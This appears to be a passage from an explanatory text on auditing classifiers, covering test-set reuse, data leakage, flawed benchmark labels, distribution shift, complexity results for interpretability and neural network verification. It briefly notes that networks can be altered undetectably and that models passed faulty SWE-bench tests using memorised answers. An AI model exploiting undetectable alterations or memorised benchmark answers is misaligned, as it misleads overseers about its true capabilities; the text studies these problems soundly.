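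Fregonara and colleagues tested the forbidden practice of choosing a network by its test score. For each of eight network designs on each of five tasks, they made 30 fresh splits of the data and trained 30 networks per split with randomly chosen settings, 36,000 networks in all. They then compared the network that did best on the validation set with the one that did best on the test set. On CIFAR-10, the two had the same test accuracy in 48% of the splits, nearly always because they were the same network. On one of the language tasks, the figure was only 13%. The average gain from choosing on the test set was usually smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and the ranking of the designs barely changed.

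They argue that researchers should admit to the practice openly instead of hiding it. This is reasonable if the aim is to rank networks that have all been treated the same way. An auditor who wants to know how often one particular classifier is right has more reason to worry, because the error always makes the classifier look more accurate than it is, and averaging over repeated runs doesn't remove it. The settings were also drawn at random, and a developer who used each score to choose the next settings could make the error larger.

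### Leakage

Leakage can put information directly into the data, whereas reuse affects the test set through the developer's choices. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a false relationship between the inputs and the label, created by how people collected, sampled or prepared the data. This relationship improves the classifier's test results but doesn't hold when the classifier is put to use.

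They distinguish eight types. The simplest is having no test set at all. Another is having related cases on both sides of the split. If a refrigerator reports every minute and a developer splits the readings at random, almost every test reading will have a near-copy from the same batch in the training set, and a network that has memorised its examples will score very well. The developer can avoid this by assigning all of a refrigerator's readings to one set or the other, as Zech and colleagues did with patients. A third type is an input that reveals the answer. One study of high blood pressure used whether patients took blood-pressure drugs as an input. A refrigerator alarm that took "staff have discarded this batch" as an input would have the same fault.

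In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 scientific fields. Their list, which they maintain on Princeton University's web page *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included 648 papers in 30 fields as of May 2024. In one review of 171 papers on law, 156 had problems. The list covers only papers that someone chose to review, so the total can't be used as a rate for science as a whole. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* suggests that the total is a vast underestimate. Most reviewers also read only the papers and not the code, which may contain further errors.

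Leakage can make complex classifiers appear to outperform simple ones when they don't. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined the prediction of civil wars, where several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex learned models far outperformed logistic regression, a much older method that passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a sigmoid. Some of the papers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, and one had used inputs that were proxies for the outcome. After the errors were corrected, the complex models did not perform substantially better. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers, so an auditor who receives only a test score and a description of the method may not find them either.

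### When the answer key is wrong

A held-out test measures agreement with the labels, which can be wrong. Suppose a laboratory had mixed up the vials, and the five batches between freezing and 8 °C that were labelled spoiled were actually sound. Both alarms would have been right about those batches, and their true scores would be 185 and 197. A developer who trusted the labels might spend months trying to make the alarm catch those five.

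OpenAI found a large problem of this kind in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. An AI model writes a change to the code, and software tests determine whether the change is correct. The models are not classifiers, but their score is also the share of cases they get right, and the software tests serve as the labels. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

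In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested. OpenAI deliberately audited problems that its model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to all 500. But the 82 faulty problems are still 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A model that failed exactly those and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure progress.

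The audit also found that some of the problems were in the models' training data. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce the original correction or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. In one case the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly ask for. OpenAI's model added it using memorized information from the software's release notes. Memorized training data can thus help a model pass a faulty test that a solution based only on the description would fail.

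Faulty tests lower a score and remembered answers raise it, so nobody can tell from the percentage alone how good the model is. The examples prove that some exposure took place, but not how many points it added. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research organisation Epoch AI independently labels the benchmark "Flawed". *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found that 38.2% reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes it more likely that the models had already met the questions.

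### Conditions missing from the sample

Even a clean test with correct labels measures accuracy only on the kinds of case it contains. Network B goes silent above about 40.8 °C, but none of the test readings is above 30 °C, so the test doesn't detect this. Network B scores 192 out of 200, the same as network A, and has the same Wilson interval. These statistics are correct for readings from this source, on which the two networks may well be equally accurate.

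The absence of hot readings does limit how common they are likely to be. If a share q of all readings were above 30 °C, the chance of drawing none in 200 would be (1 - q)^200, which falls below 5% once q is above about 1.5%. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that hot readings make up less than 1.5% of the source, but 1.5% of a year is more than five days. Reducing the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 readings without a hot one. Even if hot readings made up 1.5% and network B failed on every one, its accuracy would fall by only about 1.5 points, although such failures can destroy the vaccine.

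The mix of cases can also change when the alarm moves to a new place. In the test, 6% of readings came from frozen batches. If a colder region had 30% and everything else stayed the same, the written rule would be right on only 67% of readings, while network A would reach 97%. Distribution shift affects written rules too, although this rule is short enough for its owner to foresee the effect.

Zech and colleagues measured such a shift in a pneumonia study of 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. They used the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health reached 0.931 on new patients from the same two places, but only 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

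The network could use a shortcut, a feature that goes with the label in the training data but has no lasting connection to it. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from these two, partly because of the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image.

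To test whether networks use such a shortcut, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from these hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of those from the other hospital had pneumonia, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from the same two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

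This experiment is stronger evidence than the original drop, which could have had other causes, such as the more liberal labelling at Mount Sinai. The Indiana data had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the figures from there are uncertain. Networks trained at just one of the hospitals did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from their own hospital. External testing is necessary because nobody can tell in advance whether a network will do worse elsewhere.

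### Equal scores, different behaviour

A shortcut can improve the test score, so training may select for it. Networks A and B show a different problem, because the data favour neither classifier and chance determines which one the developer gets. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data.

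Researchers trained 50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. On the ordinary test images, the networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Scores on the ordinary images did not reliably predict which networks would do best on the pixelated ones. The drop in average accuracy was still far larger than the differences between networks, so pixelation caused most of the loss, and the seed affected only how large it was.

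The same thing happened when D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions performed very similarly on the standard test set but varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. There were only 287 such images, but the difference was larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.007). A hospital that bought one of the ten couldn't have told from the standard score whether its version was one of the better ones for that camera.

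Small models are also at risk. D'Amour and colleagues fitted a textbook epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate and how long a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, the number of infections depends almost entirely on one combination of the two, so many different pairs fit the data equally well. The peaks they predict can differ by orders of magnitude. The formula is short enough to read, but the data could not determine its parameters. Epidemiologists deal with this by using outside knowledge, such as how long patients usually remain infectious. Someone writing an alarm rule does the same when they base a limit on a vaccine's freezing point.

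These drops were measured on networks from 2018 to 2020 and may be larger or smaller for newer ones. The limitation still applies to newer networks, because a random test cannot distinguish between classifiers that give the same answers on every case in it. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, in which the tester chooses cases to check a particular requirement. Some stress tests use data from a new source, some report the score separately for each group of cases, and some change one feature of an input to see whether the answer changes when it should not.

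## What can be proved about a rule and about a network

A proof covers every case, including those a test would not sample. Before proving anything, an auditor has to turn a vague question, such as "why did it decide this?", into one with an exact answer. Computer scientists can then work out how quickly the effort of answering it grows with the classifier's size.

### Three questions about the alarm

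Suppose the refrigerator's sensor reports the temperature in tenths of a degree, from -20.0 to 50.0 °C, which gives 701 possible readings. The device also logs the date, the clinic and whether the door is open. The alarm follows the written rule and sounds above 8 °C.

The smallest change that flips the decision for a reading of 5.0 °C is 3.1 degrees, because 8.1 °C is the lowest reading that sets off the alarm.

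A set of facts is sufficient for a decision if the decision stays the same whatever the other facts are. Here the temperature is sufficient on its own, because the rule ignores the date, the clinic and the door. No smaller set is sufficient, because someone who knows nothing about the case can't tell which side of 8 °C the reading is on.

How many cases get a given decision? The alarm sounds at 420 of the 701 readings.

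An auditor can answer the same questions about a network by running it on every reading, because only one temperature varies. Network A sounds the alarm at 620 readings, because it also reacts to the 200 below zero. Network B sounds it at 528, missing the 92 readings from 40.9 to 50.0 °C. Checking every reading therefore reveals the fault that the held-out test missed.

As the number of input facts grows, it soon becomes impossible to check a classifier on every case. Thirty yes-or-no facts give more than a billion cases, and a hundred give more than 10^30. The auditor then needs a method that works from the classifier's structure, and for some kinds of classifier, probably no such method is fast.

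### Which questions have fast answers

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three kinds of classifier that take yes-or-no facts and return yes or no. A decision diagram is a flow chart of questions in which no question appears twice on any route. Decision trees are a special case. A linear classifier adds up the weights of the facts that hold and compares the total with a threshold. A multilayer network has at least one layer of hidden units, here ReLU units like those in network A.

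| Question | Decision diagram | Linear classifier | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the decision | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is this set of facts sufficient? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set of facts | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ2p-complete |
| Number of cases with a given decision | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

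The entries are complexity classes, which group problems by how the work grows:

- Polynomial: the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.
- NP: if the answer is yes, there is evidence that anyone can check in polynomial time. To check a proposed change to a case, for example, an auditor runs the network once on the altered case.
- coNP: if the answer is no, there is evidence of this kind. One counterexample shows that a set of facts is not sufficient.
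- Σ2p: if the answer is yes, someone can propose a solution, but checking it is itself a coNP problem.
- #P: the task is to count the solutions of an NP problem instead of finding one.

A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest problems in that class. A polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem would yield one for every problem in NP, but most researchers believe no such method exists.

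The methods behind the polynomial entries are quite simple. Suppose a linear alarm adds 4 points if the temperature is above 8 °C, 3 if the power has failed and 2 if the door is open, and sounds at 5 points or more. If all three facts hold, the score is 9. To find the smallest change that silences the alarm, the auditor removes facts in order of their points, largest first. Removing the 4 leaves 5, which still sounds the alarm, and removing the 3 as well leaves 2, so the smallest change is two facts. Taking facts in the same order also gives the smallest sufficient set, which is the top two, because they score 7 whether or not the door is open and no single fact reaches 5.

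In a decision diagram, the auditor works backwards from the outcomes, with one calculation per question. At each question, the minimum number of facts that must change to reach the opposite decision is the smaller of the number needed further along the route the case takes and one more than the number needed along the other route. Similarly, the share of cases that end in an alarm from any question is the average of the shares along its two routes.

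The smallest sufficient set is harder to find, even for a tree. Checking any one set is quick for a tree, but the number of possible sets doubles with every added fact. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) explains that a network has this difficulty too, and that checking even one set for a network is coNP-complete.

### How a network can contain a puzzle

Networks are hard to analyse because their units can perform logical operations. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then max(0, 1 - x) is "not x" and max(0, x + y - 1) is "x and y". Combining these gives "or", so a network can encode any logical formula. Barceló and colleagues prove that a formula can be translated into a network in polynomial time. Any fast method for analysing all networks would therefore solve problems about logical formulas for which no fast method is known.

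They use a problem about graphs, which is easier to picture as a museum. Three rooms are joined in a triangle by three corridors, and a camera in a room watches every corridor that leads out of it. Let a, b and c be 1 if the room has a camera and 0 if it doesn't. A simplified version of their construction needs one hidden unit per corridor:

- h1 = max(0, 1 - a - b)
- h2 = max(0, 1 - b - c)
- h3 = max(0, 1 - a - c)
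- z = 0.5 - h1 - h2 - h3
- answer "yes" if z is above 0

Each hidden unit is 1 if no camera watches its corridor and 0 otherwise, so the network outputs "yes" exactly when every corridor has a camera at one end or the other. The value of z is -2.5 with no cameras, -0.5 with one and 0.5 with two. Starting from no cameras, it therefore takes at least two to change the output from "no" to "yes", which is also the fewest that can watch the whole museum.

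Finding the fewest cameras is quick with three rooms, but for a museum of any size and layout it is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete. A polynomial-time method for finding the smallest change to a network's input would also solve this problem and every other problem in NP in polynomial time. Counting the inputs that get a "yes" is hard for a related reason, because their number equals the number of solutions to the formula.

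The problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer, such as the museum network. Barceló and colleagues found that depth still matters on a finer scale of difficulty. For networks whose weights have few digits, and under an assumption that specialists accept, finding the smallest change is strictly harder with 36 layers than with 6.

### From 3 pieces to more than 10^25

The algebra that recovered network A's rule treated each linear piece separately, which is practical for the 3 pieces of network A or the 4 of network B.

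With two inputs, each unit's joint is a line across a plane. Three lines in general position divide the plane into 7 regions, and the network can follow a different formula in each. For m units in one hidden layer and n inputs, the largest possible number of regions is

C(m,0) + C(m,1) + ... + C(m,n)

where C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of m. With one input this gives 1 + m, which matches both networks. With 100 units and 30 measured inputs it gives about 5 × 10^25. An auditor who checked a billion pieces per second would need about 1.6 billion years.

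This network is tiny by modern standards, with about 3,200 parameters. The number of pieces rules out solving every one, but it doesn't prove that every other method is slow. A network with an enormous number of pieces can still allow a short proof if one argument covers many of them at once.

### Worst cases, and hard questions about simple classifiers

The table's entries describe worst cases. "NP-complete" means that no known method is fast on every network, but a particular trained network may still be easy to analyse. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also don't claim to have measured how well a person understands a classifier, which is what most definitions of interpretability are about.

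Worst cases matter more when someone has a reason to cause them. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a person can alter a network in ways that no efficient test can detect.

Counting is #P-complete for a linear score, so the table also doesn't divide classifiers neatly into readable and unreadable ones. This matters less in practice, because Barceló and colleagues show that the count is fast to compute when the weights are small whole numbers and fast to approximate closely for any weights. Neither method is available for networks unless standard complexity assumptions are false.

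An auditor may also want to know whether a fact such as age ever affects the decision. Bassan and colleagues show that this question can be answered in polynomial time for decision diagrams but is coNP-complete for both linear classifiers and networks. Suppose that a score gives 14, 23, 31 and 47 points for four facts and 1 point for being over 60, and that the threshold is 70. Age matters only if the other points can add up to exactly 69. None of the 16 combinations does, so age never changes a decision, even though it has a weight. If the threshold were 69, age would matter for anyone with only the first three facts, which give 68 points. Each additional fact doubles the number of combinations, so someone can read every number in a long score of this kind and still not know whether age ever changes a decision.

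Some questions are easier to answer about the whole classifier than about a single case. One case can have exponentially many minimal sufficient sets, but Bassan and colleagues prove that only one minimal set of facts suffices in every case. An auditor can find it by checking each fact in turn, in any order, and removing it if the remaining facts still suffice. This takes polynomial time for a decision diagram, while for a network each check is coNP-complete, though the auditor needs only one check per fact.

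Written rules can be hard to analyse too. Suppose a lender refuses a loan if any rule on a list applies and grants it otherwise. To find out whether anyone can get a loan, an auditor has to check whether an applicant could fail at least one condition in every rule without any of those failures contradicting each other. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to be quick for a rule base the size of XCON's.

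In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) analysed decision trees, sets and lists of if-then rules, and ensembles, in which many such classifiers vote. They found that some explanations are harder to compute for sets of rules than for trees. Trying every change to at most k of n facts takes roughly n^k steps, and for sets and lists of rules, probably no method can keep the exponent from growing with k. They also looked for restrictions that make questions tractable, such as a limit on the number of rules. Written rules therefore have an advantage when they are short, but can lose it as people add to them.

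### How a verification tool works

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the output. It tries either to prove that the condition holds for every input in the range or to find a counterexample. If it runs out of time before doing either, it remains unknown whether the condition holds.

The leading tools calculate bounds on the output and split the input range when the bounds are too loose. Suppose an auditor wants to prove that network A sounds the alarm at every temperature from 9 to 50 °C. Over this range, h1 is between 2.7 and 39.6, and h2 is 0. The output z is therefore at least 1.1 × 2.7 - 1.98 = 0.99, which is above 0. This one calculation covers every temperature in the range, including those between the sensor's 0.1 °C steps.

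For network B, the third unit is between 0 and 20, so the lower bound on z is 2.97 - 3 × 20 - 1.98 = -59.01. The upper bound is 41.58. These bounds are inconclusive because the lower one combines the value of h1 at 9 °C with the value of h3 at 50 °C, and these cannot occur together. The verifier therefore splits the range at 30 °C. In the lower part h3 is 0, so z is again at least 0.99 and the alarm always sounds. In the upper part the bounds are still inconclusive, but running the network at 45 °C gives z = -8.37, a counterexample.

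Real verifiers use sloping lines as bounds, which are tighter than fixed numbers. Many also search for counterexamples before attempting a proof. On a hard problem, the splitting can produce so many parts that the tool runs out of time.

### What the tools can now prove

Early verification work targeted a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 hidden units, about 13,000 parameters and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the aircraft. Katz and colleagues published ten properties to check for these networks in 2017. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools each solved all 186 problems in this set, within a limit of about two minutes per problem.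 They proved the property for 139 problems and found a counterexample for the other 47.

The winner overall was α,β-CROWN, developed by a team based mainly at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition. Its results on seven sets of problems show how uneven progress has been:

| Task | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
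|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photographs, small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
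| Photographs, VGG-16 network | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool proved all 18 properties of the largest network, including some that allowed changes to only a few pixels. It left more than a third of the problems open for the vision transformers, although their designers had kept them shallow and narrow to make verification easier. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, use more complicated operations than ReLU. The percentages don't describe ordinary photographs, because the people who set the problems for the transformers and for the networks with 100 and 200 classes had removed many of the easy ones.

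Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe one such network that classified 83.5% of its test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a verifier proved that the answer was right and would stay right if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, classified 57.2% of the images correctly, and 35.5% were proved to stay right under changes of that size. It is still hard to train a network that is both highly accurate and provably able to withstand large changes.

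### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers are programs, and they sometimes give wrong answers. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, which came second, had none on record, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months.

A false counterexample is much easier to catch than a false proof. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but a false claim that a property holds is usually caught only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 problems, while no other tool managed more than 123. The people who set the problems had removed any for which they found a counterexample, so a false claim there would probably go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other problems, which is a reason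 to treat the extra 77 proofs as unconfirmed.

To catch such errors, the organisers include some problems whose answers they already know. One set consists of 100 logical formulas, half of which have a solution, turned into networks. Four tools solved all 100, though the formulas had at most 100 variables. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, got 14 of them wrong. The organisers eventually want to require every claim that a property holds to come with a proof that another program can check.

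Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round the numbers, and different software can round them differently. When an output is very close to the threshold, a proof about the network's formula may not hold for the program that computes it.

### A proof needs a stated property

For the refrigerator, an auditor can state the full requirement, which is that the alarm must sound at every temperature above 8 °C and at every temperature of -0.5 °C or below. Network A meets this requirement, but the written rule and network B do not. The proof shows only that network A meets the requirement. It can't show whether -0.5 °C is the right limit, because that depends on the vaccines.

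Such a requirement for recognising a tumour would have to be a condition on the pixels of a scan that holds exactly when the patient has a tumour. No one knows how to state that condition, so developers train networks on labelled scans.

An auditor can still prove weaker properties of a network. In many of the competition's image problems, the task is to determine whether the network's answer stays the same when every pixel of a particular image changes slightly. This is a useful check on stability, but it covers only slight variations on the chosen images, and it takes the label for each image as given. If a network misses a tumour, a proof of stability shows that it would also miss the tumour in every slightly altered copy of the scan.

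The sentence classifier in the competition shows how much a proof can leave out. It is meant to recognise, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The developers rephrased each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting lists. The property requires the classifier to give the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof covers the classifier's 4,000 parameters but not the much larger language model that feeds it, so a new rephrasing can land outside the box, where there is no guarantee.

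## Experiments with rules and trained models on the same task

A short rule is easier to check than a large network, but few people will want it if it is wrong much more often. Researchers can compare error rates by building several kinds of classifier for one task and testing them on the same cases. The older experiments mostly compared experts' rules with learned classifiers. Some later ones compared human-readable learned classifiers with unreadable ones.

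### Experts' rules and learned classifiers

Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky published an early comparison in 1980. They worked with experts to write rules for diagnosing soybean diseases, and had a program called AQ11 derive a second set of rules from examples. AQ11's rules picked the correct disease for more than 97% of test cases, and the experts' rules for about 72%. Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, note that the result surprised the two researchers, but also that AQ11 had used some expert knowledge. Both classifiers were sets of readable rules, so the gain in accuracy did not come from using a classifier that was harder to read.

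Ben-David and Mandel ran their own experiment with learning models that had no expert knowledge. They asked business students to grade about 100 imaginary lecturers, each described by four qualities on a five-point scale, and then to write rules that would reproduce their grades. Only 14 students completed both parts, and they wrote about 13 rules each. For each student, the researchers trained a network on 70% of the grades and tested it on the rest. The average squared error was 0.319 for the networks and 1.269 for the students' rules, and the network did better for all 14 students.

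The students' rules thus predicted the students' judgments less well than a network trained only on examples of those judgments. This fits Feigenbaum's remark that an expert knows more than he is aware of knowing. But the comparison put written rules at a disadvantage, because the students were not experts and did not revise their rules, whereas PUFF's engineers revised theirs repeatedly.

In *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models versus "Hand Crafted" Expert Systems*, Ben-David and Frank tested a more professional set of rules, an expert system that a large Israeli financial institution used to sort loan applicants into ten grades. They had 390 of its decisions, along with the correct grade for each, and compared the system with 36 methods from a standard software package, all at their default settings. They trained each method on nine-tenths of the cases, used it to predict the remaining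 tenth, and repeated this until it had predicted every case.

| Classifier | Correct | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, the best of the 36 | 48.7% | 0.329 |
| OneR, a rule that uses one input | 46.9% | 0.257 |
| Expert system | 43.3% | 0.312 |
| Neural network | 42.3% | 0.247 |
| Always the most common grade | 29.2% | 0 |

Twenty learned classifiers had higher accuracy than the expert system, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With only 390 cases, the expert system's accuracy had a margin of error of almost 6 points either way, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of a few points.

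Kappa adjusts accuracy for lucky guesses. It equals (a - c)/(1 - c), where a is the classifier's accuracy and c is the accuracy it would get by assigning the same mix of grades at random. The expert system ranked third by kappa, while OneR fell from 8th place to 22nd because more of its accuracy came from choosing common grades.

The learned classifiers did better when the researchers treated the grades as numbers and measured how far each prediction was from the correct one. By this measure, seven methods significantly beat the expert system, and the best had an average error about 20% smaller. Ben-David and Frank consider matching the exact grade a more appropriate test because the grades were ordered categories rather than quantities. A lender might disagree, since a prediction that is slightly off probably costs less than one that is far off.

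### When one or two facts are enough

Robert Holte introduced OneR in 1993. It builds the best rule for each input alone and keeps the rule with the fewest errors on the training set. Holte found that such rules did fairly well on many of the datasets then used by researchers. OneR also did well on Ben-David and Frank's data, and they conclude from this that very few of the recorded facts about applicants affected the correct grade.

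Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that a logistic regression using only age and the number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use for the same purpose. On the records of about 7,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, the regression was right about 67% of the time and COMPAS about 65%. Anyone can read the regression's formula, but the company that sells COMPAS keeps its formula secret.

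A more flexible classifier with seven inputs did no better than the one with two. This suggests that the records contained little else that could help predict who would reoffend. When a few facts contain most of the useful information, a complex classifier is harder to read than a simple one and predicts little or no better.

### The pneumonia study

In the 1990s, a US research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit them to hospital and treat the others at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. Medical experts chose 46 facts about each patient, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained eight kinds of classifier on 9,847 patients and tested them on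 the other 4,352.

Three of the eight were a neural network, logistic regression, and a program that learned if-then rules. One of these rules predicted that a patient under 23 with a blood oxygen reading above 47.5 would survive. The program produced 738 rules, and a second program selected between 90 and 427 of them for each version of the classifier.

In the main test, each classifier selected the patients it predicted would survive, and the researchers counted how many of them had died. When the classifiers selected 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of those selected had died, with every method. When they selected between 10% and 60%, the error rates of all eight classifiers stayed within 1 percentage point of each other.

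*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) looks back on the project and describes neural networks as its most accurate method. On this dataset the network's AUC was about 0.02 higher than that of logistic regression. On another pneumonia dataset, the network's AUC was 0.86 and logistic regression's was 0.77. The researchers nevertheless decided the network was too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

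The reason was a rule, learned by the rule-learning program from one of the datasets, that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true of the patients in the data because hospitals considered asthmatic patients with pneumonia to be in great danger and often sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

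A classifier that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the treatment that was keeping them alive. The doctors needed to know who would die without hospital care, but the labels only recorded deaths among patients who had received it. A held-out test could not reveal the mistake, because the asthmatic patients in the test set had received the same intensive treatment, and so the asthma rule would have improved the test score.

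The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern, since it had trained on the same kind of data and was more accurate. They knew they could correct it by removing asthma from the inputs, retraining the network without asthmatic patients, or changing those patients' labels to "died". But they had discovered the problem only because another classifier was readable, and they could not tell what else the network had learned. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, the network might recommend sending them home too.

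Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a doctor could see the negative weight on asthma in its formula and correct the error by changing the weight to zero or a positive number. The rule-learning program's classifiers were less convenient to check, since their 90 to 427 rules take much longer to read than one formula.

### Whether readability costs accuracy

Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data with a newer kind of readable model. It adds up 56 terms to give each patient a risk score. Most terms are curves that show how the risk changes with one fact, such as age, and a few are coloured maps that show how it changes with a pair of facts. Training sets the shape of every curve, and a person can look at each one separately or redraw it.

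They tested it on the same 4,352 patients as the original study and on a far larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. The table gives the AUC for each.

| Model | Pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest, an ensemble of decision trees | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees, another ensemble | 0.849 | 0.784 |
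| Curves and maps | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The readable model was the best on pneumonia and practically equal to the best on the second task. Part of its advantage on pneumonia came from learning its curves from the data. For the logistic regression, medical experts had divided each measurement into ranges, such as ages 55 to 63 and 64 to 68. When Caruana and colleagues gave the readable model these ranges instead of the original measurements, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which is a direct estimate of the small loss caused by the hand-chosen cut-offs.

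The curves also showed problems that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. The model had learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk of death, probably for the same reason as with asthma. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later summary of the work, says the researchers believe the old network had also learned the pattern for chest pain. No one had suspected it, because the rule-learning program had not produced a rule about it.

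Cynthia Rudin, who helped develop CORELS, argued in 2019 that accuracy and readability need not conflict. She thinks a well-built readable model can usually match a complex one when the inputs are meaningful facts in a table. Caruana and colleagues start from the view that developers must often trade one for the other, although their own results do not show such a trade. Lipton had warned earlier that insisting on transparent models to win doctors' trust could get in the way of better health care. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, 2005) likewise stresses the importance of the highest possible predictive performance.

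For tables of meaningful facts, these experiments mostly support Rudin, provided that the developer uses a good readable method rather than just the simplest one. On the second hospital task, logistic regression was 0.03 behind. However, the readable model for that task had 4,456 terms, so it is readable only in a loose sense. Caruana and colleagues explained it by showing the six most important terms for each of three patients. A doctor can follow that explanation, but it leaves out most of the model. The experiments also provide little evidence about photographs or free text, where no single pixel or word has a fixed meaning that a curve could show.

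### Errors that a guideline would have avoided

In *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability*, Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues (2024) compared a network with two rules drawn from public health guidelines on diabetes. The first rule predicts diabetes if a person's body mass index is at least 30 and their blood glucose is at least 126. The second predicts no diabetes if the index is at most 25 and the glucose is at most 100. Anyone else, such as a person with an index of 27, gets no prediction from the rules.

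The researchers trained the network on the records of 768 women, and it was right about 76% of the time. It could classify every case, but it got wrong about 10% of the cases that the rules had got right. These errors were all in the same direction, with the network missing 12.7% of the women with diabetes whom the first rule had correctly identified. A clinic that replaced the guideline with the network would have introduced these errors.

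Sirocchi and colleagues then trained a second network with a loss that gave 2.5 times as much weight to examples the rules classified correctly. This network missed only 4.6% of those women, though a slightly larger share of its positive predictions were false alarms. Its overall accuracy was almost the same, at 76.5%, so overall accuracy alone gave no reason to prefer either network.

### Checking mathematical answers

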